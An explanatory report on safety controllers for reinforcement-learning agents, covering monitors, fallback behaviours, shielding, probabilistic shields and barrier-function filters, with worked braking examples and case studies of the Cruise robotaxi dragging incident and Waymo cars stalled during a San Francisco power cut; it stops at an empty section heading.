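# Safety controllers and fallback heuristics for learning agents, and when they can be removed after training

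## What a safety controller does for a learning agent

A safety controller monitors an automated agent and overrides it when its next action would risk harm. Engineers add safety controllers to robots, aircraft and industrial plant whose main controller is too complex to verify, and the override is often a very simple rule, such as braking or backing up. Safety controllers predate modern machine learning, but they have a new use in learning agents, which improve by trial and error. Some errors, such as hitting a person or getting a robot wedged in a corner, are too serious to allow even in training. But a learning agent adapts to everything around it, including the safety controller, so it matters a great deal whether engineers keep or remove the controller after training.

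### Learning by trial and error

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives a description of its environment's current condition, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. For a robot that carries parcels along a hospital corridor, the state might include its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The action might be a speed command, and the reward might be a large positive number for a delivery and a small negative one for every second that passes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, and is now usually a neural network.

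Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. In each round of training, the policy acts, and the learning algorithm records what happened and adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. When training ends, engineers usually freeze the policy and put it to use, which is called deployment.

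The loop only works if the agent tries things. An untrained policy is close to random, and the algorithm has little basis for ranking an action that nobody has taken. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that guarantee safety, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note that an ordinary agent explores randomly and repeats undesired actions many times before it learns a good policy. A large penalty for crashing doesn't remove the problem, because the penalty arrives after the crash. Methods that put safety only into the training objective can therefore be unsafe during training, especially at the start. They usually settle on a safer policy, but this isn't guaranteed.

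The worst that can happen when an agent explores freely in a game is that it loses. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe a factory arm learning to place objects, where free exploration could damage the arm or nearby equipment, or injure people working nearby. Even when nothing is damaged, attempts on real machines use time, energy and human effort for supervision and resets, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, and a failed attempt may leave a robot unable to continue its original plan. The common solution is to train in simulation and transfer the policy to the real machine, but Hamilton and colleagues warn that the transfer can cause poor performance and undesirable behaviour. A safety controller instead lets the agent explore and intervenes before the exploration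 does damage.

### Collisions and stalls

The corridor robot can fail by hitting someone or by never arriving. Computer scientists have treated these as different kinds of failure since Leslie Lamport distinguished "safety" from "liveness" in 1977. The standard formal account is Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), which models a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A safety property rules out some bad thing, and any run that violates it has an identifiable moment after which no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness property requires some good thing to happen eventually, and every finite stretch of behaviour has some continuation that satisfies it.

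A collision happens at a definite time, but a stall, meaning a failure in which the agent stops making progress, often doesn't. A robot that has spent an hour rocking back and forth between two chairs could still get free in the next minute. A robot whose wheels have come off the floor, and which can never move again unaided, is a borderline case. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and by the same reasoning this robot has suffered a bad thing at a definite time.

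A monitor that must decide now cannot use a requirement that something happen "eventually", so engineers usually replace it with a deadline. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), a newsletter essay on software specification, lists finite time limits among the safety properties because a missed deadline occurs at a specific moment. A simple program can check a rule such as "advance one metre every thirty seconds", but the thirty seconds are a guess, and a robot waiting for a hospital bed to pass will break the rule without being stuck.

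The same essay points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, which causes most of the trouble with safety controllers. A controller designed only to prevent collisions can achieve a perfect record by keeping the robot parked. Agents can also learn this themselves, and Krasowski and colleagues list among the pitfalls of safety rewards an agent that learns to act safely while ignoring its task.

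A safety controller's effect on task progress depends on what it does after stepping in. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares responses on a robot that handles batteries, using the same danger test and margin throughout. Retreating from the hazard preserved substantially more task success than holding still. Small corrections that stayed close to the policy's command also did not measurably improve task success, and they left considerably more of the hazard in place. The paper's explanation is that a small correction can keep the load near the edge of the forbidden region, while a retreat moves it away. The comparison covers only one hazard on one kind of task, but it is evidence against treating freezing as the cautious default.

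A rule meant to prevent stalls can also cause collisions. Suppose engineers fit the corridor robot with a rule that pushes it forward whenever it has stood still for too long. If it stopped because someone was lying on the floor, the rule will push it into that person.

### Monitor, intervention rule, fallback

A safety controller has three parts, which recent papers define in nearly the same way. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a monitor, a fallback and an intervention mechanism. The monitor takes the state, and usually the proposed action, and computes how much safety margin remains. The fallback is a simple behaviour meant to keep the system out of forbidden states. The intervention mechanism, which this report calls the intervention rule, determines when and how the fallback applies. Each change the controller makes to the agent's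 action is an intervention.

The corridor robot shows how they fit together. Suppose it travels at 1.5 metres per second, can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, and receives a new command every 0.2 seconds. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), or 0.75 metres. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for a braking rover. A trolley stands 0.9 metres ahead, and the policy's proposed command is to keep the same speed.

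The monitor predicts the result of that command. In 0.2 seconds the robot would cover 0.3 metres, leaving a gap of 0.6 metres. Its stopping distance is 0.75 metres, so the margin would be minus 0.15 metres. The intervention rule discards the policy's command if the margin would fall below zero. The fallback applies full braking instead, and the robot stops 0.15 metres short of the trolley.

The monitor has to test the state *after* the proposed action. When the command was proposed, the gap still exceeded the stopping distance, so a monitor that checked only the current state would have allowed it. One step later, even braking as hard as possible, the robot would still hit the trolley at about 0.7 metres per second. Phan and colleagues call an action unrecoverable if, within one time step, it takes the system to a state from which the fallback can no longer guarantee safety.

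This fallback works from only part of the safe set, which is the set of states from which some available behaviour can avoid failure for good. A robot that could swerve as well as brake might safely drive closer to the trolley. Staying inside the smaller region gives a guarantee by induction. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states the general result that the system remains safe at every later step if it starts where the fallback can keep it safe and the controller rejects every action that fails the monitor. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers used. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the true stopping distance is 1.5 metres, and the monitor in the example intervenes far too late.

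The intervention rule can blend commands instead of switching between them. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a base design that also monitors stopping margin but, when that margin falls below a threshold, blends the policy's command with braking at a fixed ratio. Similar mechanisms go by different names. "Safety filter" usually means a controller that passes safe actions unchanged and corrects the rest, and the term "run time assurance" is common in aerospace work.

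In the example, every part worked as intended, but the parcel is still undelivered. The robot may creep a few centimetres closer until the monitor rejects every forward command. Braking prevents a collision, but if the policy keeps commanding forward motion, the robot stays stopped until the trolley moves.

### From Simplex to shielding

This design dates from the 1990s and was not originally meant for learning systems. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and defence systems to be able to replace their software without shutting down. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, which created what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improved version, but if they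 upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Their Simplex architecture let the new program run the plant while a trusted safety unit guarded against its errors. They demonstrated it on a computer balancing an inverted pendulum (a pole that falls over unless something keeps correcting it) and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software. They report that the audience could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the scheme to a deposition process used in making semiconductors.

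Lui Sha's later work generalized the idea under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The system runs the fast program with a timer and checks its output. If the output is wrong or the timer runs out, the system uses the slow program instead.

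Physical control is harder than sorting, because often no test can establish whether a command is *correct*. Sha's method therefore rejects any command that might take the system outside the range of states that the simple controller can stabilise, and accepts all others without proof that they are correct. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws developed for the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

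Classical Simplex suits a learning agent poorly in two ways. Phan and colleagues point out that once the simple controller takes over, it keeps control forever. That may be acceptable after a faulty upgrade, but the corridor robot would permanently lose its learned controller the first time a trolley triggered a takeover. The design also treats the complex controller as a black box, so an intervention protects the plant but doesn't help the complex controller learn.

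Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea under the name "shielding". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield, a safety controller computed in advance from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, or after the agent, where it replaces only the agent's unsafe choices.

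Putting the shield after the agent creates a problem that Simplex never had, because the learning algorithm must decide which action to credit when the shield replaces the agent's choice. For example, the agent might propose driving on, but the shield makes the robot brake, and a reward follows. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The algorithm can punish the proposed action, which signals that the action was unsafe but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe actions. Or it can give the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned, but then unsafe proposals may well become part of the best policy, because the shield always replaces them with harmless actions. The paper concludes that the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

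### In training, at deployment, or both

Engineers can train a policy without a safety controller, somewhere that failures do little harm, typically in simulation, and add one at deployment. This is Simplex with a neural network as the complex controller. A shield placed after the agent suits this approach well because, as Alshiekh and colleagues observe, it works on a policy that has stopped learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

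The controller can also stay on during both training and deployment, as Alshiekh and colleagues intended; their definition of safe reinforcement learning requires the safety rule to hold in both phases. A controller that remains part of the deployed agent is a permanent controller. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives an example in which agents learn both what command to send and how long to wait before the next one, with a safety override active in both phases. Disabling the override and its penalty shortened the average interval between commands from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and by smaller factors on a pendulum and a quadrotor. The comparison shows that the override was worth having, but not how much of the benefit came from better training and how much from the override acting during deployment.

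The remaining arrangement is a training-only controller, which protects the agent while it learns and is absent at deployment. The deployed system is simpler, doesn't need the monitor's sensors or computing time, and avoids unnecessary interventions. But the policy must then be safe by itself, which it never had to be during training. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and evaluated them with and without the controller. They conclude that training with one always carries a risk of dependence, meaning that the agent needs the controller to behave safely or successfully.

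In a small experiment, Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance a simulated pendulum. They replaced every unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained on the replacement as though the agent had chosen it. After a million steps of training, they tested the policies from 1,000 random starting states, ending each run at the first unrecoverable action. These policies proposed an unrecoverable action in every run. Policies trained with the same two learning algorithms, but penalised for their unrecoverable proposals, never proposed one. Whether a policy trained with a controller learns to avoid unrecoverable actions therefore depends on what the learning algorithm receives when the controller steps in.

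## Writing the fallback behaviour

Engineers write a fallback for the moments when they trust the policy least, so they keep it simple enough to predict. It usually stops the machine, steers it away from the hazard, returns it to an earlier safe position, hands control to an older rule-based controller, or calls a person. Each choice relies on certain facts about the machine and its surroundings and can do harm when those facts change.

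### How much room a stop needs

A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, takes two seconds to stop. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, which gives 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres. If full braking starts 12 metres from a wall, the car stops with 2 metres to spare, but if it starts 9 metres away, the car hits the wall at about 3 metres per second, however good the monitor is.

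At this speed, then, the braking fallback protects only states with more than 10 metres of clear road. At 5 metres per second it needs 2.5 metres and at 20 it needs 40, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. Whether a state is safe depends on the gap d and the speed v together. Braking protects the states in which

d > v²/(2a)

and the difference between the two sides is the margin.

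Full braking keeps this margin constant because the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v. The stopping distance changes at rate (v/a) × (−a) = −v. With the wall at 12 metres, the car has covered 7.5 metres after one second and slowed to 5 metres per second. It has 4.5 metres left and needs 2.5, so the margin is still 2 metres. A car that starts braking with a positive margin keeps that margin until it stops, and can then stay where it is. Every state with a positive margin is therefore in the safe set, which also includes the states from which only a swerve would work.

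The formula omits the delay before the brakes act. *SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas et al., 2022) describes a collision-avoidance system for an indoor robot whose software takes 0.1 seconds to react. The system projects the robot's current motion forward for a time t + v/(2a), where t is the reaction time, and brakes as hard as possible if the projected path touches an obstacle. At a constant speed v, the projection covers vt + v²/(2a), which is the reaction distance plus the braking distance. With a 0.1-second delay, the car in the example would need 11 metres to stop instead of 10.

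Srouji and colleagues assume that obstacles stay still and that the robot's braking limits are known. A person walking towards the car at 1.5 metres per second, however, covers another 3 metres in the 2.1 seconds before it stops, so the car would need about 14 metres.

Stopping is also useful only if the machine is safe once it has stopped. A car usually is, but not on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, because its wings produce too little lift below a certain speed. It can circle at a safe height instead, but only while the fuel lasts. The ground robot in *SAFER* balances on its wheels and would fall over if its motors lost power, so it has to make a controlled stop.

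### Steering away and going back

At high speed, a swerve needs less road than a stop. Suppose the same car can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared and has to move 2 metres across to clear an obstacle. That takes √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds, at any forward speed. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 18 metres in that time but needs 40 metres to stop. At 5 metres per second, it travels 4.5 metres but needs only 2.5 metres to stop. These figures leave out the room needed to straighten up, and swerving only works if the next lane is clear.

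A steering fallback therefore has to plan around everything nearby, and the planning can fail. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Navigation Tasks* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) starts from a standard design that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The solver uses a model of the robot's motion to search for a sequence of speeds and turns that begins close to the agent's proposed action and keeps a minimum distance from the nearest obstacles. With several obstacles, it often finds no sequence that satisfies every constraint. The paper replaces the minimum distance with a penalty that rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. The solver then fails less often, but the robot may come closer than the minimum distance. Engineers who keep the hard limit need a second fallback, such as braking, for steps where the solver fails.

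In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues (2023) adapted a formally verified controller, meaning one with a mathematical proof of safety, from earlier work on aircraft. The controller allows for uncertainty in how the vehicle and any moving obstacles will behave. It overrides the main planner only in a "critical state", where only a restricted set of actions guarantees that the vehicle can still avoid collisions later. The proof rules out collisions within the mathematical model. Genin and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions in demanding simulations, and they also tested the system on a one-fifth-scale vehicle.

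Retreating to an earlier position needs less planning, because the machine was safe there a moment ago. The battery-handling robot described earlier did better by retreating from a hazard than by holding still. But a retreat works only if the way back is still open and the machine can reverse what it has done. A robot that has rolled off a kerb can't climb back up, and a drone that flies home on a low battery may not get there.

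### Handing control to older rules

If a plant has run for years on conventional rules, those rules are an obvious fallback. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a learned system that controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within a set of safety limits. The local control system checked the settings before applying them. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its on-site rules and heuristics. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%. DeepMind and Google later tried learned control in two other commercial facilities with the equipment maker Trane Technologies, and in 2022 they reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

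Cooling suits this kind of handover because large volumes of air and water usually warm up slowly enough for the old rules to take effect, and the data centres still had those rules in working order. An old controller that nobody maintains or tests is a much weaker fallback. Any fallback must also be able to cope with whatever condition the agent leaves behind, as in Sha's Boeing 777 example.

### Getting a stuck robot moving

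A robot that is already stuck needs a different kind of fallback, since braking will only keep it there. Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) had to write one for *FastRLAP*, in which a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car learned to race around indoor and outdoor courses from camera images. An inexperienced policy crashes often, and the car practised with nobody to put it back on the course.

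The program registers a collision if the car's sideways acceleration exceeds a threshold, and treats the car as stuck if it has moved less than half a metre in three seconds. A recovery script then chooses a random steering angle and reverses the car a short distance before the learned policy takes over again. Because the angle is random, a second attempt will probably differ from the first. Stachowicz and colleagues mention learned recovery policies as an alternative, but found this script sufficient.

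The script sped up learning on a simulated dirt track. The agent finished its first lap in 173 seconds with the script and 405 seconds without it, and Stachowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to the long periods the agent spent stuck when it had no script. The median of its last five laps was 18.1 seconds with the script and 25.1 without. These results come from only one track. Unlike the real car, the simulated robot can turn on the spot, so the car may need the script more. On a small indoor course, the real car's best lap took 10.9 seconds, compared with 17 for the slow demonstration lap a person drove to show it the route.

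Engineers can't simply remove this script after training, because the policy can command only forward motion. A car with its nose against a wall may have no way to free itself, however long the policy has trained. To remove the script, engineers would have to let the policy command reverse and learn when to use it. Better driving makes stalls rarer, but the car still needs a way to recover when one happens. *RACER* (2024) reports that a later system, on a car of the same scale, learned to drive fast while largely avoiding failures in training.

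The corridor robot from the previous section would need a more careful fallback. The racing car's camera faces forward, so it reverses blind, which is tolerable for a toy-sized car on an empty course but not for a hospital robot with patients behind it. The progress timer also needs a measurement that stays accurate during a stall. Spinning wheels can register movement when the robot is stuck, and Stachowicz and colleagues used a tracking camera indoors because wheel slip made it impractical to estimate position from wheel speeds.

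The timer must also distinguish a stuck robot from one that is waiting. A simple test is whether the motors have received a command to move. The test should not use the policy's proposed action, because the policy may propose moving forward while the braking fallback holds the robot back from a person, and the recovery script would then start when the robot should stay still. A robot that has waited behind a trolley for several minutes may still need help, but a longer timer and a new route would suit it better than reversing.

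The fallback should also limit the number of attempts. Suppose that 10% of stalls are hopeless, such as when the robot's wheels have left the floor, and that each attempt frees the robot from any other stall half the time. Out of 1,000 stalls, 100 are hopeless, and about 28 of the other 900 also outlast five attempts. After five failures, the chance that the stall is hopeless has risen from 10% to about 78%, so the fallback should call a person. The published *FastRLAP* algorithm has no such limit. The count should return to zero only after real progress, say five metres, because otherwise a robot that keeps freeing itself by a few centimetres will never reach the limit.

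### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

Recovery scripts get a robot moving again, which is dangerous if something is underneath it. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved with something underneath it in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company sent to the US road-safety regulator, explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling over out of traffic and remaining stationary, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, which makes sense after a minor bump because a car left in a traffic lane could cause a second crash.

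In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses two outside investigations to reconstruct a collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a pedestrian. A human driver hit the pedestrian first, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. But its software had classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a pullover manoeuvre. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged her 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped when the software detected that a wheel was slipping, but the software never detected that someone was trapped. The car might otherwise have gone on for up to 30 metres.

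Pulling over was suitable only if the software had identified the collision correctly and the ground beneath and around the car was clear. Koopman notes that the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors at the moment of impact, so the information was poor just when the fallback depended on it. According to Cruise's summary of the technical investigation, a map error also contributed. The software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane, the one it was trying to reach.

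The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite its name, this means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. The car had already stopped when the manoeuvre began.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 units and said the update would have kept the car still. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for modest test driving to reveal. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from remote staff before it moved again. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. His shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), concludes that waiting for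 remote confirmation would have avoided the dragging.

### The Waymo cars that waited

Waiting for remote confirmation caused a different failure two years later. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

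The system worked at most junctions. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a company blog post, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

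The city's account is much less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way, and two fires where the cars obstructed crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

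The 96% figure is weak evidence that the stops did little harm, because it doesn't show how long each car stood still or what was behind it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or the ratio of remote operators to cars.

That ratio matters because calling for help is practical only if few cars need it at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. Fourteen remote workers are just enough to keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, the company needs 80 workers. Waymo introduced its confirmation rule early in its deployment and found it effective in smaller outages. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management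 failure", not a software failure in the cars.

More remote staff would not have solved everything. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car without a connection can't reach remote staff. Waymo, however, attributes the delays to the volume of requests. Some stopped cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that remote staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

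Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars need to send fewer requests. In May 2026, after a request from the state regulator's staff, it also submitted information on procedures for rider safety during disruptions, according to CPUC (2026). Even with these changes, some requests will go unanswered.

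Engineers need to give each request for help a time limit and decide what the car does when the limit expires. After a collision with a pedestrian, the car should stay still, because moving could kill someone and waiting usually only blocks a lane. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it could proceed as at a four-way stop once the way is clear, or pull over before the junction if it can't tell whether the way is clear.

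## Deciding when the controller takes over

Even a good fallback fails if it starts too late, and one that starts too often keeps the agent from doing its job. The intervention rule determines at every step whether the controller intervenes. It can switch to the fallback, remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or change the agent's action just enough to make it safe.

### Switching to the fallback

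The most direct rule is to simulate the agent's proposed action for one step, then simulate the fallback from the resulting state. If any predicted state is unsafe, the fallback takes over immediately.

The car from the previous section is travelling at 10 metres per second, and its brakes slow it at 5 metres per second squared. The agent proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for the next 0.1 seconds. The car would travel 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second. It would then need 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 metres to stop. The rule therefore overrides the agent if the wall is less than 11.41 metres away.

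The distance at which the controller takes over depends on the action the agent proposes. The car needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at once, and 11 metres if it holds its speed for 0.1 seconds first. With the wall 11.2 metres away, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the agent proposes accelerating, the controller brakes as hard as it can, although holding the same speed would have been safe.

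In general, let x be the current state, a the proposed action and f(x, a) the model's prediction of the state one step later. The rule computes

x₁ = f(x, a), x₂ = f(x₁, fallback(x₁)), x₃ = f(x₂, fallback(x₂)), …

until the fallback has brought the machine to a state where it can safely remain, such as a standstill. The action goes ahead only if every state in the sequence is safe. Krasowski and colleagues include this end condition in their account of the check. Without it, the simulation could stop one step before a collision.

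The fallback can take over too late to prevent a collision if the rule simulates only the agent and switches only when the forecast contains a collision. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that inertia and delays keep this popular method from guaranteeing safety. Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall and needs 10 metres to stop, so braking can no longer prevent a crash. If the forecast covers only the next half second, in which the car would travel 5 metres at a steady speed, it contains no collision and the agent stays in control.

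Switching to the fallback at the edge of the region it can handle is safe, but Miller and colleagues show that it can also rule out safe uses of the agent. For example, a rule based only on braking prevents a late swerve into an empty lane.

### Deleting unsafe actions in advance

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses one, which researchers call masking. Suppose the car's agent can only brake, hold speed or accelerate. At 11.2 metres from the wall, the shield removes "accelerate" and the agent picks one of the other two. At 10.5 metres, the shield leaves only "brake".

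Alshiekh and colleagues compute such a shield from two automata, which are diagrams of states and permitted transitions. One represents the safety rule, and the other is a rough model of the environment. Combining them gives a game in which the environment picks each observation and the controller picks each action. The controller wins if it never enters a forbidden state.

Solving the game means finding the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does. The standard method works backwards. It starts with all permitted states and deletes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set. Each deletion can expose further states, so the method repeats until nothing changes. In each remaining state s, the shield allows

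allowed(s) = {a : every state that could follow a is in W}.

The example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve could let in 6 litres before it may close, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to its limit. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may reopen. The figures 93 and 4 follow from the rule and the model, so nobody had to work them out by hand.

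Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It deletes an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The shield guarantees safety only when the environment behaves as the model allows. If water flowed in at 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow even if the shield worked as designed.

A shield can also enforce a deadline, as Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. In principle, it could enforce the corridor robot's rule of one metre every thirty seconds. But if a person in the model can block the corridor indefinitely, no strategy can both meet the deadline and avoid the person, so the game has no winning region. The engineers would have to add an exception for a blocked path.

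Masking checks every available action, whereas switching checks only the one the agent proposes. Krasowski and colleagues note that when computing the whole set of safe actions takes too long, a ready-made fallback is the only feasible replacement.

### Accepting a small risk

On a slippery floor, almost any movement carries some chance of a collision. A shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe would block nearly every movement, so probabilistic shields allow actions whose risk is below a threshold.

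Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the chance of failure from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose driving on gives a robot a 10% chance of skidding, and even the best response to a skid fails 30% of the time. If there is no other danger, the risk is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. The paper's sample program looks 15 steps ahead with a threshold of 5%, which would allow this action.

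Risk can accumulate over a journey even when each action stays within its limit. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current step, but the agent may then take another permitted risk. A robot that takes a separate 3% risk of failure at each of 20 junctions has a 46% chance of at least one failure.

When every action exceeds the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows only the least risky ones. Könighofer and colleagues set the threshold relative to the safest action, so at least one action is always allowed. For example, if the risks are 30%, 32% and 60%, a shield with a tolerance of 5 percentage points above the minimum lets the agent choose between the first two.

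Computing all these risks in advance is impractical in large environments, because the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute them while the agent runs. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor doesn't have to choose where to go next until it reaches the end, so the shield can analyse its options on the way. They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake.

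The analysis has no guaranteed finishing time, so the agent must be able to wait safely for the result. It also covers only a limited number of steps, so an agent can pass every check and still reach a state where all its options are dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues advise looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points.

### Making the smallest correction

A driving agent chooses from a continuous range of accelerations, and full braking is often a much larger change than safety requires. A smallest-correction filter finds the safe action closest to the proposed one. Its usual tool is a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, h can be the braking margin from the previous section,

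h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the gap, v the speed and b the braking deceleration.

If the car accelerates at rate u, with negative values for braking, the gap shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance changes at rate vu/b. The margin therefore changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b).

The filter allows u only if dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number chosen by the engineers. The margin may shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, and a moving car must brake at full force. Rearranging the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

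u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With the wall 11.2 metres away, h is 1.2 metres. If α is 10 per second, the limit is 5 × (1.2 − 1) = 1 metre per second squared. If the agent proposes 2, the filter reduces it to 1, whereas the switching rule would have applied full braking. If α is 1 per second, the limit at this distance is −4.4, which is nearly full braking. A small α makes the filter act early and gently, so with α at 1 the car has to start slowing when it is 20 metres from the wall.

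The formula assumes continuous control. If the filter allows an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and holds it for 0.1 seconds, the car ends the step with about 6 millimetres less room than it needs to stop. Checking the predicted state at the end of the step gives a slightly stricter limit of 0.97 metres per second squared. The error is tiny here but grows with longer steps.

For a machine with several controls, such as steering and speed, the filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. Among the actions that satisfy the barrier condition, it chooses the one with the smallest squared distance from the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues write the general version as a search for the nearest action that passes a safety check. They point out that some sets of actions have no sensible measure of distance, which is a common difficulty when the options are separate commands.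 Engineers also need a suitable h, and Miller and colleagues note that constructing one can be hard when nobody knows the unsafe regions in advance.

The nearest safe action can also be useless. For example, a slow robot that can move in any direction may have a long wall between it and its goal. The agent always commands the robot to move straight towards the goal. As the robot nears the wall, the filter reduces the part of the command that points into the wall and leaves the sideways part alone. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal, where the sideways part is zero. The nearest safe action is then to stand still, so the robot stays there indefinitely. This is a deadlock, caused by the agent and the filter together.

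Whether a random nudge can free a deadlocked robot depends on the shape of the obstacle. In front of a round pillar, the robot deadlocks only if it approaches exactly along the line to the goal. A nudge is enough to free it, because even a slight offset gives it some sideways motion that carries it further round the pillar. At the long wall, a nudge moves the robot a little to one side and the agent's next commands bring it back. The robot needs a route round the end of the wall, which a filter that looks only one step ahead can't find. Engineers can add a route planner, or a stall timer, like the ones in the previous section, that triggers a longer detour.

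### Acting too early or too late

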